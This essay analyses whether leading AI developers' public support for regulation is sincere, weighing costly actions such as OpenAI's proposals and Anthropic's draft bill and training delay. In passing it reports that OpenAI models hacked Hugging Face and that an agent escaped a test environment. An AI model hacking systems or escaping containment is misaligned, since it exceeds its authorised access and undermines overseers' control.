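A company's support for regulation is better evidence of sincerity if the company has to give something up, keeps supporting the rules when a bill could actually pass, and would be bound more tightly than its rivals. A company that only wanted to advertise could do it with less sacrifice by just talking. One that only wanted to look responsible would probably back away once a bill might pass, and one that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would have little reason to support rules that bind itself more.

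Suppose an official thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would call for "sensible regulation", a call raises the probability that the company is sincere from 50% to only 53%. If 40% of sincere companies and 10% of insincere ones would delay a valuable model, a delay raises that probability from 50% to 80%. These figures are invented, but they show why the official should give the most weight to actions that insincere companies would rarely take.

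A sincere company can still fail the test. In the example of the two developers, it would want a rule that binds both equally but might refuse to go first. It might also believe that falling behind a reckless rival would make the world less safe. Outsiders can't easily distinguish that belief from a wish to win.

### OpenAI, from licensing to limits

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and take licences away from companies that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits. Needing a licence can seriously harm a company, since the government can refuse to grant one.

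Whenever legislators were ready to act, OpenAI asked for less regulation than the proposal called for. *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, noted that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act despite its public calls for regulation. OpenAI then opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, though neither bill would have required a licence. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. He may have changed his mind about the risks or about China.

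OpenAI's position changed again in 2026. After its models hacked Hugging Face, it asked California and Congress for stronger rules. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models because an agent had escaped from a test environment. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes called the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*).

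That criticism is too harsh because a limit can come later, but the proposal doesn't restrict OpenAI until someone sets one. By contrast, OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and no law required it. But a company has to repair its test environment after an agent escapes, so an insincere company might have paused too.

### Anthropic's record

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode questioned Anthropic's motives in October 2026, and Dario Amodei replied with a list of safety decisions that he said had been very costly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces both sides. Amodei listed support for SB 53 when regulation was politically unpopular, strict filters against biological weapons, a delay to the Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies, among other decisions. Calvin's examples included deals for $500 billion of computing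 power and a revision of Anthropic's safety framework that dropped the company's promise to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't be confident about the risks.

Some items on Amodei's list are better evidence than others. SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic already did, so complying took little extra effort, though Amodei says the company had argued for a stronger version. Support for export controls, also on the list, loses Anthropic some goodwill but hurts its Chinese rivals much more. The biological filters are more persuasive, because they can block legitimate customers and competitors can choose weaker ones. On Calvin's side, the dropped promise matters most, because keeping it could have required the greatest sacrifice from Anthropic. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

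The same month, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Anthropic's draft would have let outside evaluators certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have weighed the harm to the developer. The draft would also have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced AI. Hashim did credit it with better provisions on security and automated AI research.

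Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft bill did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the section on state laws and argued that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The fear of abuse had a basis, since the government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. But the draft is the strongest evidence against taking the company's public position at face value, because Anthropic wrote it for legislators who might act on it and did not publish it.

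Six weeks later, Amodei asked for much more in a second essay on slowing AI. He called for mandatory testing by the government or evaluators it licenses, and for the government to have the power to block both training and release. He also wrote that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). In the meantime, critics had attacked the draft and Democrats had won Congress. Amodei could have been responding to either, or stating what he had wanted all along.

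### What the training delay cost

In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. More than 100 technical staff moved from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, or making models behave as people intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also will not use any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training it.

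These measures bind only Anthropic, so they can't be an attempt to raise rivals' costs. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seem to have been less worried. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that caution may also reassure shareholders.

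The delay will probably do little to slow AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The estimate doesn't cover how safe the next model will be, and better security could be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

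| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, Anthropic's own promise | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei proposes for law | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The first column gives Lifland's estimates, which assume that the waits continue while AI progress accelerates. The second column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not an independent check on the first. All these delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), said could greatly reduce the risk.

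Anthropic promised a 14-day waiting period for itself and proposed 60 to 90 days for everyone. A sincere company in the two-developer example would also do a little alone and ask for more from all, but so would a company that expected Congress to do nothing. If the new Congress that meets in January takes up a waiting period, Anthropic may have to decide whether to lobby for the full 90 days, and its decision could show which explanation is right.

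### Where the other developers differ

Meta has been the most consistent opponent of rules on advanced models. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, argued for focusing on current problems rather than "speculative future risks". Strict testing before release would have threatened Meta's strategy more than OpenAI's, because Meta let anyone download its leading models, and a developer can't recall a model once it has been downloaded.

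In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI training, and he launched xAI a few months later. He endorsed SB 1047 days before the final vote, when his support could still affect the outcome. But xAI was then behind its rivals and could have gained from anything that slowed them.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has long said that AI is too important not to regulate, but Google opposed SB 1047. Microsoft backed licensing for the most capable models in May 2023. In July 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia led an open letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI signed after a short delay and Anthropic did not, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Microsoft's two positions are compatible if it wanted licences only for models more dangerous than those now available to download.

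When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft publicly agreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had already dissented (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Agreeing in principle required the other executives to give up very little.

| Position | Cost to the company | Did it last when a bill could pass? | Whom it binds most |
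|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI proposes licensing, 2023 | Potentially high | No | All leading developers |
| Musk backs SB 1047, 2024 | Moderate | Yes | All leading developers, most of them ahead of xAI |
| Anthropic backs SB 53, 2025 | Low, apart from political risk | Yes | Large developers with weaker safety frameworks |
| Anthropic delays training, 2026 | Uncertain, perhaps substantial | No bill was involved | Anthropic |
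| OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence, 2026 | None until someone sets a limit | Nobody has tested it yet | Whoever reaches a limit first |

### Critics from both directions

Some critics think safety talk serves the largest companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis in 2023 of trying to capture regulation by spreading fear. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The paper *Law Proofing the Future* similarly argues that technology laws written in a panic tend to protect established firms, and that courts should therefore apply general law on harm and fraud instead.

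Anthropic replied to Sacks that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a good answer for that law, but a future licensing system might not have one. Stigler's theory also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI, Google and Meta spent 2024 and 2025 fighting the laws that supposedly protected them. The critics have interests too. Masnick pointed out that investors who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models cheered when Trump did so.

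Other critics think the industry's real aim is to have no rules. Transformer argued in 2024 that the quarrel between people worried about catastrophe and people worried about bias had hidden a much larger lobbying effort against both groups. It cited Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that two-thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with industry. This account fits the companies' behaviour in 2024 and 2025 well, but it fits less well with 2026, when OpenAI asked for compulsory testing and Anthropic asked for government to have the power to block models.

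Both groups of critics could be right about the same company. A developer might prefer no law to one that burdens its rivals, and prefer either to a strict law. It would then oppose all bills as long as it could block them, and advocate regulation once some law looked certain.

Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. His defence is a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are commercially viable and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. OpenAI says that only shared rules can keep cautious companies from falling behind. Both arguments are plausible, but they also justify continuing to build the most advanced AI, as a company interested only in profit would do.

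### What officials gain when developers disagree

An official who hears from one developer that a safety rule is unworkable can ask a competitor whether it agrees. When trade associations objected to SB 53, legislators could point to a leading developer that supported it. Economists who study persuasion have found that competing advocates reveal the most when their interests conflict, because each has a reason to disclose what the other would like to hide.

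This protection disappears where developers' interests coincide. Suppose rules are scored from 0 (no law) to 100 (a complete pause), and one developer asks for 10 and another for 50. A committee that averages their requests will choose 30. If it gave equal weight to an advocacy group asking for 90, it would choose 50. Without that group, the argument between the two companies could look like a full debate even if nobody had argued for anything above 50.

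A pause is the clearest example. Amodei wrote in November that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. No leading developer argues for that, so officials can't get a rival developer's estimate of what a pause would require. But companies can come to accept a wider range of measures. In 2023 Altman and Amodei both declined to support a pause of any length, and by the end of 2026 both their companies had voluntarily delayed training.

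Disagreement between developers also helps officials less when it concerns values, because an official can check a claim about how long a test takes but not which executive cares more about humanity. In November 2026, after rival executives spoke up for keeping humans in charge of AI, Amodei accused them of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

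### Judging effects without settling motives

Outsiders can rule out some motives for particular acts, such as Anthropic's delay, but they can't identify a company's one true reason. A company's founders, researchers, lobbyists and shareholders may want the same rule for different reasons. Amodei was right when he told Calvin that people could suggest an ulterior motive for every item on his list. Internal documents would help more than further public statements, as the leaked bill showed.

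Legislators can evaluate a rule without knowing why a developer supports it, by asking whether it would reduce harm, whether a new company could comply, and whether officials could strengthen it later. Whatever Anthropic intended, its draft did badly on the last question because it gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators.

The chemical company DuPont provides a precedent for a company supporting regulation of its own product. It was the largest maker of CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, and for years it opposed limits on them. In 1986 it began to support an international agreement. People still argue over whether the science persuaded DuPont or it expected to profit from selling substitutes. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed the following year, ended nearly all production of CFCs, and the ozone layer is recovering.
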